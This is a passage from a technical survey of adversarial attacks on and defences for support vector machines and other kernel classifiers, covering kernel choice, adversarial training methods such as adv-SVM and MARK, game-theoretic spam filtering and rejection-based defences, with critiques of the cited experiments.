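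For spam, Demontis and colleagues recorded whether each of 200 terms appeared in an email, and the attacker could add or remove terms. For PDF malware, they counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add them. They used 250 legitimate and 250 malicious examples in each training and test set and averaged the results over five repetitions. In both tasks, the SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker's budget grew.

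The octagonal penalty was a reasonable compromise between sparsity and security. In Russu's account of the PDF experiment, it set 69% of the weights to zero, compared with 91% for the ℓ1 penalty and none for the standard SVM, and the resulting classifier was still more secure than the standard SVM. In the spam experiment, where the tuning emphasised security more, it set only 12% of the weights to zero.

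Demontis and colleagues also measured how even the weights were, by dividing the average absolute weight by the largest. On the PDF files, the standard SVM scored higher (47%) than the octagonal SVM (29%), even though the octagonal SVM was more secure. The measure counts all weights alike, but an attacker who can only add keywords benefits only from keywords with negative weights.

They measured performance at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, a generous limit, since few people would accept a spam filter that blocks one legitimate email in ten. Russu used a stricter limit of 1% in another test, which split 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam emails equally between training and testing. This allowed about 12 false alarms in each test set. The ℓ∞ penalty was again much more secure than the ℓ2 penalty against sparse attacks, and the ℓ2 penalty was more secure against dense attacks on digits.

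That test also gave the two classes different error costs. Katsumata and Takeda, whom Russu cites, had shown that this is equivalent to assuming larger disturbances for one class than for the other. Unequal costs make sense for evasion, where only malicious inputs change. But moving the boundary away from the malicious examples brings it closer to the legitimate ones, which causes more false alarms. After the threshold was reset to a 1% false alarm rate, unequal costs improved security only slightly.

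### The theorem in kernel feature space

Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to kernel SVMs by replacing each xᵢ with φ(xᵢ). The adversary moves the points φ(xᵢ) in feature space by a total of at most c, and the matching penalty is the ordinary SVM penalty on the length of w.

The equation still requires that no hyperplane separate the data, but a Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training examples. When the data are separable, the formula gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For instance, if a malicious example lies at 1 and a legitimate one at −1 on a line, with g(x) = 2x and c = 0.5, moving either one 0.5 towards the other puts it exactly on the margin. The hinge loss stays at zero, but the formula gives a loss of 1.

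A larger problem is that attackers edit inputs, not points in kernel feature space. Robustness in feature space gives some robustness in input space, but the amount depends on the kernel's width. A total budget of 10 in feature space covers changes to 45 training examples, each with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, if γ = 0.1, but to only 7 if γ = 10.

Russu adds that an attack that is sparse in input space is no longer sparse once the kernel is applied, because changing a single feature of x changes its similarity to almost every training example. A designer therefore has to choose the kernel to match the attack, rather than the penalty as with a linear SVM.

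### How far an attack can move the score

Russu's argument for choosing a kernel starts from a bound on how far an attack can lower the score. Let M be the weighted total of the input's similarities to the malicious support vectors and L the total for the legitimate ones, so that g(x) = M − L + b. Take a Laplacian kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖₁), which uses the sum of absolute differences. By the triangle inequality, an edit of ℓ1 size r can't reduce any similarity to less than exp(−γr) times its original value. Russu concludes that the score can fall by at most

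(M − L)(1 − exp(−γr)),

and gives the same formula for the Gaussian kernel, with r as the ℓ2 size and r² in place of r.

This bound is incorrect. If b = 0, it implies that the score can never change sign, so no attack could succeed. But in the worked example with γ = 0.5, an edit of 1.2 takes the score from 0.885 to −0.121. The bound does not account for the attacker moving towards the legitimate support vectors, which raises their similarities instead of lowering them. The Gaussian version has a further error, because squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality.

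One can repair the Laplacian version. An edit of size r multiplies M by at least exp(−γr) and L by at most exp(γr). Without an offset, a malicious input therefore keeps its label if

r < ln(M/L) / 2γ.

For the malicious input in the worked example, this guarantees a distance of 1.0 at any γ, close to the true distance of 1.1. The guarantee would usually be much smaller for an SVM with hundreds of support vectors, because the two totals are then closer together.

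The repaired bound gives some support to Russu's main recommendation, which is to use the Laplacian kernel against sparse attacks and the Gaussian kernel against dense ones. With γ = 0.1 in both formulas, for example, the recommended kernel keeps the changed input more similar to the original in both of the following cases. If an attacker spreads a change with an ℓ2 size of 1 evenly over 100 features, its ℓ1 size is 10, and the similarity falls to 0.90 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.37 with the Laplacian. If the attacker instead puts an ℓ1 budget of 10 into one feature, the similarity falls to 0.37 with the Laplacian kernel and 0.00005 with the Gaussian.

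But how fast a similarity falls does not by itself determine where the decision boundary lies. Russu's kernel experiment doesn't test the recommendation, because it covers only Laplacian SVMs under sparse attacks and has no Gaussian SVM for comparison. The experiments by Yadav and colleagues don't test it either, because their Laplacian kernel uses Euclidean distance.

Russu also recommends a smaller γ, because it widens the kernel and so makes the score change more slowly. However, a wider kernel also tends to make the scores smaller. At (0.5, 0) in the worked example, reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.09, but the boundary is still 0.5 away.

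### Enclosing the legitimate class

Russu's point about the sign of b does not depend on the faulty bound. Because g(x) approaches b far from the training data, a negative b lets an attacker evade the SVM with an input that resembles nothing in the training data. If b is positive, the SVM labels such inputs malicious and the legitimate region is enclosed, so the attacker has to imitate legitimate inputs, which is usually harder.

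Enclosure doesn't help if the attacker can give a malicious file the same feature values as a legitimate one, because no classifier that uses those features can tell the two apart. Russu attributes such evasion to the choice of features, not to the classifier.

A designer can enclose the legitimate class by using a wider kernel for the malicious support vectors than for the legitimate ones. In the worked example, setting γ to 0.1 for the malicious support vector and 0.5 for the legitimate one changes the boundary from a vertical line to a circle centred at (−1.5, 0) with radius 1.12. The distance from (1.1, 0) to the boundary grows from 1.1 to 1.48, and an attacker can no longer evade the SVM by moving far away. But the SVM now flags legitimate inputs outside the circle, including any between −0.38 and 0 on the horizontal axis.

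With two widths, the kernel is no longer symmetric, so standard SVM training may not converge. Russu therefore represents each input by its similarities to the training examples and trains a linear SVM on these features.

Unequal error costs can also change the shape of the region. The constant C caps the weight of each support vector, and Russu suggests a smaller C for malicious examples and possibly a larger one for legitimate examples. The effect is hard to predict because SVM training forces the two classes to have the same total weight, so capping the malicious weights also limits the legitimate total. Adjusting the bias b afterwards to reach a chosen false-alarm rate may require quite different costs, and Russu concedes that no general rule follows.

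Russu compared an ordinary Laplacian SVM with versions that used unequal costs or unequal widths. The test used PDF files, with 5,000 for training, 5,000 for testing, 100 features, and sparse attacks with budgets of up to 100. When each SVM flagged 1% of legitimate files, both modified versions detected more of the altered malware than the ordinary one, and unequal costs worked better than unequal widths. But choosing the settings required simulated attacks on part of the training data, which Russu calls computationally demanding, so the method lost some of its intended speed advantage.

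In another experiment, Russu combined a random forest with a Gaussian one-class SVM, which trains only on legitimate files and flags anything unlike them. A second one-class SVM merged their scores. The attack disguised malware by adding function calls from legitimate files. At false-alarm rates of 0.2% for JavaScript in PDF files and 1% for Flash files, the forest alone missed many of the disguised files, while the combination caught most of them. On unaltered files, the combination did about as well as the best forest.

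These attacks did not target the combination of the forest and the one-class SVM, though. They added calls from more and more legitimate files to the malware, which made it resemble legitimate files to the forest but look unusual to the one-class SVM. An attacker who knew about the one-class SVM could add fewer calls and check the SVM's score while adding them.

### The 2026 tests of smoothness, length scale and ridge penalty

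Yadav and colleagues varied the kernel's settings one at a time. They used kernel ridge regression, attacked it with PGD and report the results as graphs:

- Smoothness: they compared the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and infinity at the same length scale and ridge penalty. Robust accuracy fell as ν rose on KMNIST, on QMNIST (handwritten digits) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On FashionMNIST the four kernels were close together, in no clear order.
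- Length scale: for the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale often lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy at larger budgets. The results for the Gaussian kernel were less regular and varied between datasets.
- Ridge penalty: small and moderate values made little difference. Large ones improved robustness to larger changes on every dataset except SVHN, at a cost in clean accuracy.

The table uses their SVM results to compare the two extreme kernels by robust accuracy under PGD with ℓ∞ budgets.

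| Budget | FashionMNIST, Laplacian | FashionMNIST, Gaussian | KMNIST, Laplacian | KMNIST, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 4/255 | 82.2% | 73.2% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| 8/255 | 69.1% | 50.7% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| 20/255 | 34.8% | 8.3% | 60.4% | 49.5% |
| 40/255 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 3.9% |

The Laplacian SVM does better than the Gaussian SVM on FashionMNIST at every perturbation budget. On KMNIST, the Gaussian SVM does better at small budgets, and the Laplacian SVM does better only at budgets above 8/255. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of kernel smoothness, because Yadav and colleagues chose the length scale and regularization separately for each SVM.

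Kernel logistic regression gave the opposite result. On KMNIST with a budget of 40/255, robust accuracy was 12.5% with the Laplacian kernel and 73.4% with the Gaussian, though the Gaussian figure is doubtful because PGD may have failed on that model. If PGD did not fail, the advantage of less smooth kernels depends on the training loss and length scale.

The finding on length scale also contradicts Russu's advice to use a wider kernel. It agrees with Han and Rubinstein's results for plain gradient descent, but their gradient-quotient attack succeeded against narrow kernels, which is a reason for caution.

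### Could masking explain these results?

The worked example shows how testing with PGD alone could make smooth kernels look weaker than they are. All four Matérn kernels have σ = 1, and the attack starts from the malicious input at (1.1, 0). The boundary is the vertical line through the origin in each case, so all four classifiers are equally robust at this input, but the first gradient step differs.

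| Kernel | Force from (1, 0) | Force from (−1, 0) | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian (ν = 1/2) | 0.905 right | 0.122 left | away from the boundary |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.252 right | 0.166 left | away from the boundary |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.163 right | 0.182 left | towards the boundary |
| Gaussian | 0.100 right | 0.232 left | towards the boundary |

Plain descent therefore fails against the two rougher kernels and succeeds against the two smoother ones. The results differ because the input is so close to the malicious support vector. The example shows that an experiment that fixes σ and relies on gradients can rank kernels by smoothness even when their boundaries are identical. It doesn't show that the Matérn results are wrong, because test images are rarely this close to a training image.

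A short length scale also makes PGD results hard to interpret. With a very narrow kernel, the nearest training examples determine the label, much as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. The boundary then tends to run midway between examples of different classes, which could be a real improvement over a wide kernel that places it closer to one of them. But the nearest examples also dominate the gradient and can point an attack in the wrong direction. Either effect would make PGD succeed less often as σ shrinks, so the graphs can't distinguish between them.

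Yadav and colleagues used SPSA to check for gradient masking, but on the models they had tuned for accuracy rather than across the range of settings in these tests. At 40/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the tuned Laplacian kernel ridge regression to 3.2% on FashionMNIST and 13.5% on KMNIST. This makes widespread masking unlikely at the tuned length scales but provides little evidence about much shorter ones.

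Testing each length scale with label-only and transfer attacks would be a better check and would take little computation. If evading the narrow kernel still required larger changes to the input, the evidence for its robustness would be much stronger. Until then, the Laplacian kernel results justify investigating short length scales but not relying on them for security.

A designer who chooses the kernel by its resistance to a weak attack faces the same problem. At (1.1, 0) in the worked example, a one-step attack with a budget of 2 evades the Gaussian SVM with γ = 0.5 but not the one with γ = 5, where the single step goes in the wrong direction. Tuning γ against this attack would favour the narrower kernel, although the boundary is equally close to the point with both kernels.

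## Adversarial training of kernel machines

A designer can also build the attack into training itself. In adversarial training, the designer minimises the loss on the worst allowed change to each training example:

minimise Σᵢ max{ loss(yᵢ, g(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is a min-max problem. The attacker picks each δᵢ to maximise the loss, and the designer picks the decision function g to minimise that maximum loss. For neural networks, the usual procedure alternates between running PGD on the current network and taking a training step on the altered inputs. Both the maximisation and the minimisation are awkward for kernel machines.

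### Why the problem is hard

The inner maximisation is the same as the evasion problem, and it isn't convex because g is nonlinear in x. In the worked example with γ = 5, training that relied on plain gradient descent would treat the input (1.1, 0) as safe, because descent never reaches the nearby boundary.

The outer minimisation is convex in w, but its solution may not be a finite weighted sum of kernels at the training points. Ordinary training always gives such a sum, by the representer theorem. Any part of w orthogonal to every φ(xᵢ) leaves the scores g(xᵢ) unchanged and only makes w longer, so the penalty removes it. In adversarial training, the loss also depends on g at all the points around each example. The orthogonal part may change the scores there, so removing it may increase the loss.

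Researchers have mainly replaced the problem with one of two easier ones. The first lets the attacker move φ(x) freely in kernel feature space, where g is linear. The second keeps the attacker in input space and approximates g as linear near each example.

### adv-SVM

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, took the feature-space route with a method called adv-SVM. For a Gaussian kernel, an ℓ2 change of size ε to an input moves φ(x) by at most

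ε′ = √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)).

They let the attacker move φ(xᵢ) by ε′ in any direction. The worst direction is straight along w, and it lowers the score by ε′‖w‖, so the inner maximum becomes a formula:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ) + ε′‖w‖).

The robustness theorem for ordinary SVMs limits the total change over the whole training set, whereas here every example has its own budget. The extra term sits inside the hinge loss, so an example far enough beyond the margin adds nothing. (Anyone implementing the method should use the revised version of the paper, because the conference version has an error in this objective.)

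Wu and colleagues call the new problem equivalent to adversarial training, but it is equivalent only to training against the feature-space attacker. For the attacker who edits inputs, it gives an upper bound on the loss, and Yadav and colleagues consider this kind of bound often too conservative. The bound can be too loose to train a useful classifier. With a Gaussian kernel, a score without the offset can't exceed ‖w‖, so if ε′ is 1 or more and the two classes are equally common, the average worst-case loss in the new problem is at least 1 for every w. The best solution is then w = 0, a classifier that ignores its input. This happens once ε reaches 1.18σ. For example, with training examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a kernel with γ = 5 and a budget of 0.5, adv-SVM returns w = 0, even though the vertical line midway between the examples withstands every change smaller than 1.

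Whether the method is usable on images depends on the kernel width. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 784 pixels (0.88 in the ℓ2 norm) requires an ε′ of 0.12 for γ = 0.01 and 0.80 for γ = 0.5, and the required ε′ passes 1 when γ is about 0.9.

### Training with random features

Solving this objective exactly would require the similarity between every pair of training examples. Wu and colleagues avoid that with doubly stochastic gradients, an existing method that draws two things at random at each step: a training example and a random feature, one of the random waves that together approximate the kernel. Each step then works as follows:

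1. Draw an example and a wave, and compute the example's current score from the waves drawn so far.
2. Give the new wave a coefficient that pushes the example's score towards its correct side.
3. Multiply all the earlier coefficients by 1 − η(1 + ε′C/‖w‖), where η is the step size.

Without an adversary, the factor in the last step would be 1 − η. Adversarial training therefore amounts to shrinking the old coefficients faster while the hinge loss is positive, which is the only case the paper works through. The program doesn't need to store the waves, since it can regenerate each one from the seed of its random number generator.

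Wu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the score, relative to the optimal solution, falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the typical error. The proof covers step sizes that shrink over time, and a constant step size gives nearly the same rate. It assumes that ‖w‖ never drops below ε′C, although the algorithm starts from w = 0. The optimal solution is that of the feature-space problem, so the proof does not establish how close the result comes to true adversarial training.

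### How well adv-SVM worked

The experiments used six pairs of classes, two from CIFAR-10 photographs and four from handwritten digits, with 12,000 to 200,000 images per pair. Wu and colleagues trained Gaussian SVMs with 1,024 random features in a single pass over the data and averaged the results over ten runs. They attacked with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and ten-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. They also used C&W, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the ordinary SVM and then for adv-SVM with a constant step size.

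| Classes | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, truck | 75.7 → 75.2 | 65.1 → 74.7 | 63.3 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 51.8 | 52.8 → 54.9 |
| Dog, horse | 80.7 → 80.6 | 75.2 → 78.1 | 65.6 → 67.9 | 62.4 → 65.4 | 64.4 → 66.4 |
| 1, 7 | 99.5 → 99.4 | 98.9 → 99.2 | 97.1 → 98.5 | 93.4 → 96.2 | 91.7 → 97.0 |
| 8, 9 | 99.7 → 99.6 | 99.1 → 99.5 | 98.1 → 98.7 | 83.4 → 89.4 | 91.4 → 93.3 |
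| 0, 4 | 99.5 → 99.5 | 98.8 → 99.5 | 97.8 → 99.2 | 89.4 → 95.5 | 91.9 → 95.3 |
| 6, 8 | 99.7 → 99.5 | 98.3 → 98.9 | 97.5 → 98.8 | 91.6 → 94.8 | 92.1 → 94.6 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. It took about as long as training the ordinary SVM, roughly 20 minutes on automobiles and trucks. The gains under PGD are small, though, between 0.7 and 3.1 points. The largest gain in the table, on automobiles and trucks under FGSM, mostly disappears when the attack takes ten steps instead of one.

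The attacks also seem to have been weak. C&W has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and Wu and colleagues don't report one. Without a limit, the attack should eventually fool the classifier on nearly every image, yet the ordinary SVMs still classified most of the digits correctly.

The linear SVM results in the same experiments are stranger. No ℓ∞ attack of the same size can beat FGSM's single sign step against a linear SVM, yet accuracy on automobiles and trucks was lower under PGD (60.4%) than under FGSM (70.0%). On the digits 0 and 4, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD (98.8%) than without an attack (98.4%). At least some of the attacks can't have been run at full strength against the classifier being tested. The paper also doesn't give the width of the Gaussian kernel, so readers can't work out what budget in input space the training covered. The experiments show that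 adv-SVM is fast and does little harm to clean accuracy, but they are poor evidence of its robustness.

### The same idea for regression

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the feature-space attacker to regression, where g(x) predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. Moving φ(x) by up to δ can add δ‖w‖ to the size of the error, so the worst-case loss on an example is

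(|y − g(x)| + δ‖w‖)².

Kernel ridge regression has a similar objective, with the squared error and the squared length of w as separate terms, so Ribeiro and colleagues solve a series of ridge regressions instead. After each one, example i gets the weight 1 + δ‖w‖/|yᵢ − g(xᵢ)|, and the ridge penalty becomes δ² plus δ/‖w‖ times the average absolute error. The paper prints the reciprocals of the intermediate quantities, but its method requires the formulas given here. The procedure usually converges within a few rounds.

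The penalty therefore rises automatically when the data are noisy. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that setting δ proportional to 1/√n gives error rates similar to those of ridge regression with a penalty tuned to the noise level, which is an advantage even when no attacks are expected.

The method was tested for robustness on Abalone, a standard dataset of shellfish measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

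| Training | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.1 | ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature space, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature space, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature space, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input space, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input space, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against the feature-space attacker gave better protection from input changes than training against input changes directly. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. This seems likely because input-space training hardly improved on plain ridge regression, which suggests that the optimiser never got near a good solution. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how hard the min-max problem is than of which attacker one should train against.

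The method's guarantee also covers smaller input changes than the paper's formulas indicate, because the table of equivalent input budgets appears to use δ where the derivation needs δ². With a Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the printed formula covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.23, while the corrected one covers only 0.07. Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work, so these results are not a test of SVMs.

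### Earlier work: spam filtering as a game

Before these methods, researchers had approached the same problem through game theory. The min-max problem assumes that the attacker wants to harm the designer as much as possible, but a spammer doesn't care about the harm and wants messages to arrive with little rewriting. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) therefore give each side its own objective. They model the interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a classifier first and the attacker sees it and responds.

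In their model, the attacker pays for each change according to the squared distance that φ(x) moves. The best response shifts every example along w:

φ(x) becomes φ(x) + τw,

where τ depends on the attacker's losses and on ρ, the price of changes. If the attacker simply wants low scores, for instance, τ is −1/ρ and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. The feature-space attacker of adv-SVM moves examples in the same direction, but by a fixed distance. Substituting the attacker's response turns the game into a single optimisation problem. It isn't convex in general, so standard solvers find only a local optimum.

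The theorem requires every point of kernel feature space to be the image of some input. That holds for a linear kernel but not for a Gaussian one, whose images φ(x) all have length 1. With a Gaussian kernel, a shift along w usually takes φ(x) to a point that is not the image of any email. Russu and colleagues cite such theoretical requirements as one reason game-theoretic methods saw little practical use.

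Related work models the designer and the attacker as moving at the same time. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, derive a "Nash SVM" from this idea and test it on spam. Playing the equilibrium is the designer's best choice only if the equilibrium is unique, the attacker is rational and the attacker knows nothing about the classifier in advance. A spammer who can send test messages to the filter violates the last condition, and the attacks in the preceding sections all assume at least that much access or a good surrogate.

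*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, also 2012) kept the worst-case attacker but considered only linear SVMs, for which the inner maximum has an exact formula in input space. The linear SVM with the strange results above uses this method. Wu and colleagues needed 11 hours to train it on automobiles and trucks, although much of that time may be due to the general-purpose solver they used. On the digits 8 and 9, it was also less accurate under the C&W attack (80.1%) than the undefended Gaussian SVM, but that comparison mixes the effects of the training and the kernel.

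### A penalty on the gradient

The 2026 method of Yadav and colleagues keeps the attacker in input space. For a small change δ, the score changes by about ∇g(x)·δ. The most an attacker with budget ε can achieve is then ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which for ℓ∞ attacks is the sum of its absolute entries. With the logistic loss, which never changes faster than the score, adversarial training becomes

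minimise Σᵢ [loss(yᵢ, g(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇g(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This problem is convex, and it restores a finite solution. The objective depends only on the scores and gradients at the training points, so the best g combines kernels at those points with the kernels' derivatives:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∇₂k(x, xᵢ).

Here ∇₂k is the gradient of the kernel with respect to its second input. Adding a small weighted sum of its components to a kernel is nearly the same as moving the kernel's centre away from xᵢ, so training can now shift each bump in g as well as change its height, but an image of 784 pixels needs 785 coefficients instead of one.

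For two classes, Yadav and colleagues solve the problem with primal-dual updates, which adjust the classifier and a stored attack δᵢ on each example side by side. At each step they draw a small batch of examples and, for each one,

1. change αᵢ in proportion to the error in the predicted probability,
2. subtract a multiple of the stored attack δᵢ from βᵢ,
3. add a multiple of ∇g(xᵢ) to δᵢ and clip every entry to lie between −ε and ε.

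If the gradient's signs stay the same, δᵢ soon reaches ε times those signs, which is the fast gradient sign method's step. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary kernel logistic regression. The convergence guarantee holds only for λ above zero, but the printed updates omit the shrinkage that λ should cause.

### MARK, the version for several classes

With ten classes, each image would need 7,850 coefficients. Yadav and colleagues prove that an optimal solution needs only 804, because each image needs only one direction in input space, weighted separately for each class. The set of functions of this form isn't convex, so their algorithm, MARK (Multiclass Adversarially Robust Kernel machines), runs without this restriction most of the time. For each image in a batch, it finds the class whose score has the largest gradient and adjusts the derivative coefficients to flatten that score. Every epoch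 or two, it replaces the full set of coefficients with an approximation of the nearest solution that has the restricted form.

MARK takes much longer to train than ordinary kernel logistic regression. On FashionMNIST, training took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds. For a single pair of classes, it took 15 minutes, compared with 5 seconds.

### What the penalty misses

Yadav and colleagues introduce their method as an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the gradient penalty only approximates that loss when ε is small. At (1.1, 0) in the worked example with γ = 0.5, the gradient has length 0.132. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the penalty therefore allows for a drop of 0.066 in the score, but moving the input to (0.6, 0) lowers the score by 0.24. The logistic loss there is 0.422, slightly more than the 0.412 that the penalised objective assigns to the example.

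The gap can be much wider at a training point at the centre of a narrow bump. With γ = 5, the gradient at the malicious support vector (1, 0) is practically zero, so the penalty is too, but an edit of 0.5 takes the score from 1 to 0.29. An edit therefore counts as small only if it is small compared with the length scale. Yadav and colleagues trained their ten-class models with a length scale of σ = 2 and ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST. These budgets allow ℓ2 changes of up to 0.9, 1.8 and 2.6 respectively, so on QMNIST the attacker can move an image further than the length scale.

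The convex version can also overestimate how much a small drop in score raises the loss, because the logistic loss is nearly flat for confident, correct predictions. At a score of 3 on the correct side, the loss changes at only a twentieth of the rate used in the penalty.

The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss and kernel. This excludes the SVM's hinge loss, which has a corner, and the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak. Yadav and colleagues tested the method only on logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel.

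Within these limits, adversarial training made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust on all three image sets, as the researchers expected. They also estimated the smallest change to each image that would cause a misclassification. By this measure, the adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust of the models compared, including adversarially trained neural networks. However, it had the lowest clean accuracy of 13 models on FashionMNIST, just below ordinary Gaussian kernel logistic regression.

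Those estimates came from gradient attacks, so they may overstate the gain in robustness. The derivative terms let training flatten g at the training points without necessarily moving the boundary, and a flat score makes gradient attacks fail. Even with ordinary training, Gaussian kernel logistic regression was the kernel machine whose robustness looked most doubtful. Label-only attacks on both the ordinary and adversarially trained versions would show how much of the gain is real.

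### Adding adversarial examples to the training set

In the simplest form of adversarial training, the designer attacks the trained SVM, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains with the same algorithm. Montalbano and Banchi (2024), in *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods*, tried this on SVMs with quantum kernels. A quantum circuit turns each input into a quantum state and the kernel measures how much two states overlap, while the rest of the SVM is conventional.

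Their attack moves the input against the gradient step by step until the label changes. They recommend making each step as long as the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, but to make their adversarial images they simply moved by 0.01 times the gradient at each step. The slowest attack took about 1,270 steps. For suitable circuits, a quantum computer can supply the gradient, because the gradient can be computed from kernel values at slightly shifted inputs.

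Montalbano and Banchi trained on 500 medical scans of hands and breasts, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, and tested on 100 more. They simulated two circuits with ten qubits each, and the resulting SVMs classified 99% and 100% of the test images correctly. They then made 50 adversarial images for each SVM, and each SVM misclassified all 50. In most cases a person could still recognise the original, but a few images of hands now looked like breasts, so the new label was arguably correct.

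Montalbano and Banchi added 41 of the 50 adversarial images to the training set and the other nine to the test set. The SVMs misclassified all nine before retraining. Afterwards, they classified all nine correctly, along with the 100 ordinary test images, and the researchers conclude that the defence is effective.

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the nine images came from attacks on the original SVMs. Retraining moves the boundary, and an attacker would run the attack again on the new one. The experiment measures only whether old adversarial examples transfer to the retrained SVM, which is a much weaker challenge. Nine images are also very few. A retrained SVM that still failed on a quarter of such images would classify all nine correctly about 8% of the time. A further trial on an IBM quantum computer classified one adversarial image correctly, which shows that the procedure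 runs on real hardware but not that it is robust.

Montalbano and Banchi also argue that complex quantum circuits make SVMs easier to attack. In such circuits, the kernel values for different pairs of inputs tend to be almost equal, which pushes many scores close to zero. However, a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is near, because the gradient may be just as small as the score when the kernel values hardly vary.

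## Defence by rejection, feature selection and randomisation

A designer can also defend an SVM by having it reject unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them, choosing its features with an attacker in mind, or drawing its weights at random.

### A threshold on the score

A linear SVM assigns higher confidence to inputs further from the boundary, even in regions with no training data. With a Gaussian kernel, an input's similarity to every support vector approaches zero as it moves away from them all, so each class's score approaches its offset b. If the SVM rejects any input whose highest score falls below a threshold set above all the offsets, it will reject inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

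The worked example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this defence. Its two classes have scores g and −g, so at least one score is always zero or positive, and the threshold has to be positive. The table uses γ = 0.5 and a malicious input at (1.1, 0).

| Threshold | Accepted as legitimate on the horizontal axis | Smallest change that evades |
|---|---|---|
| none | everything left of 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | −2.66 to −0.21 | 1.31 |
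| 0.5 | −2.17 to −0.44 | 1.54 |
| 0.75 | −1.71 to −0.75 | 1.85 |

A higher threshold forces the attacker closer to the legitimate support vector, but the SVM also rejects more legitimate inputs. A narrow kernel increases these rejections. With γ = 5, a threshold of 0.5 accepts legitimate inputs only within about 0.37 of the support vector.

### The iCub robot

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) tested rejection on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. Because retraining a whole neural network takes too much computing power for the robot, a fixed, pre-trained network turns each image into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler classifier learns the objects from those. Melis and colleagues compared a linear SVM, a Gaussian SVM and a Gaussian SVM that rejects an image if no class has a positive score.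 They used 28 objects in one test and seven in another, with 100 training images per object.

The attacker had full access and followed the gradient back through the network to the pixels, within an ℓ2 budget. The linear and the ordinary Gaussian SVM lost accuracy at a similar rate. The SVM with rejection was much more robust in most cases. A stricter threshold, which made each class's SVM miss another 5% of its own images, improved robustness further but caused more errors on unaltered images.

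Rejection fails once the attacker can make the 4,096 numbers the network computes from an image look like those of another object. This is easy because the network is much more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise. For changes with an ℓ2 size of 10, random noise moved the network's output by 0.022 on average and adversarial changes by 2.386, about 100 times as far. Biggio and Roli note that the altered image may still look nothing like the other object. No threshold on the SVM can then separate the altered image from real images of that object, so the designer would have to retrain the network.

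Melis and colleagues do not say that they adapted the attack to the rejection rule. The attack widens the gap between the scores of the best wrong class and the correct one, which it can do without raising the wrong class's score above the rejection threshold. Suppose the correct class scores 0.2 and the best wrong class −0.4. If the attack lowers the correct class's score to −0.9, the wrong class leads by 0.5, but the SVM rejects the image because both scores are negative.

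### Rejection on several network layers

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, extended the idea to three layers of a network. They train a Gaussian SVM on each layer's output and feed the scores of all three to a fourth Gaussian SVM, which makes the decision or rejects the image. An adversarial example then has to look normal at several stages of processing. Training needs no adversarial examples. (A related detector by Feinman and colleagues, which *FADER* (2020) describes, instead estimates how densely the training data lie around an image's representation in the last hidden layer.)

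The tests used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10,000 images for training the SVMs and 1,000 for testing, over five runs. Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of unaltered images. Without an attack, the undefended networks were slightly more accurate. Under attack, both forms of rejection did better than the undefended networks, and using three layers was slightly better than using only the last. Both forms of rejection failed at larger attack budgets.

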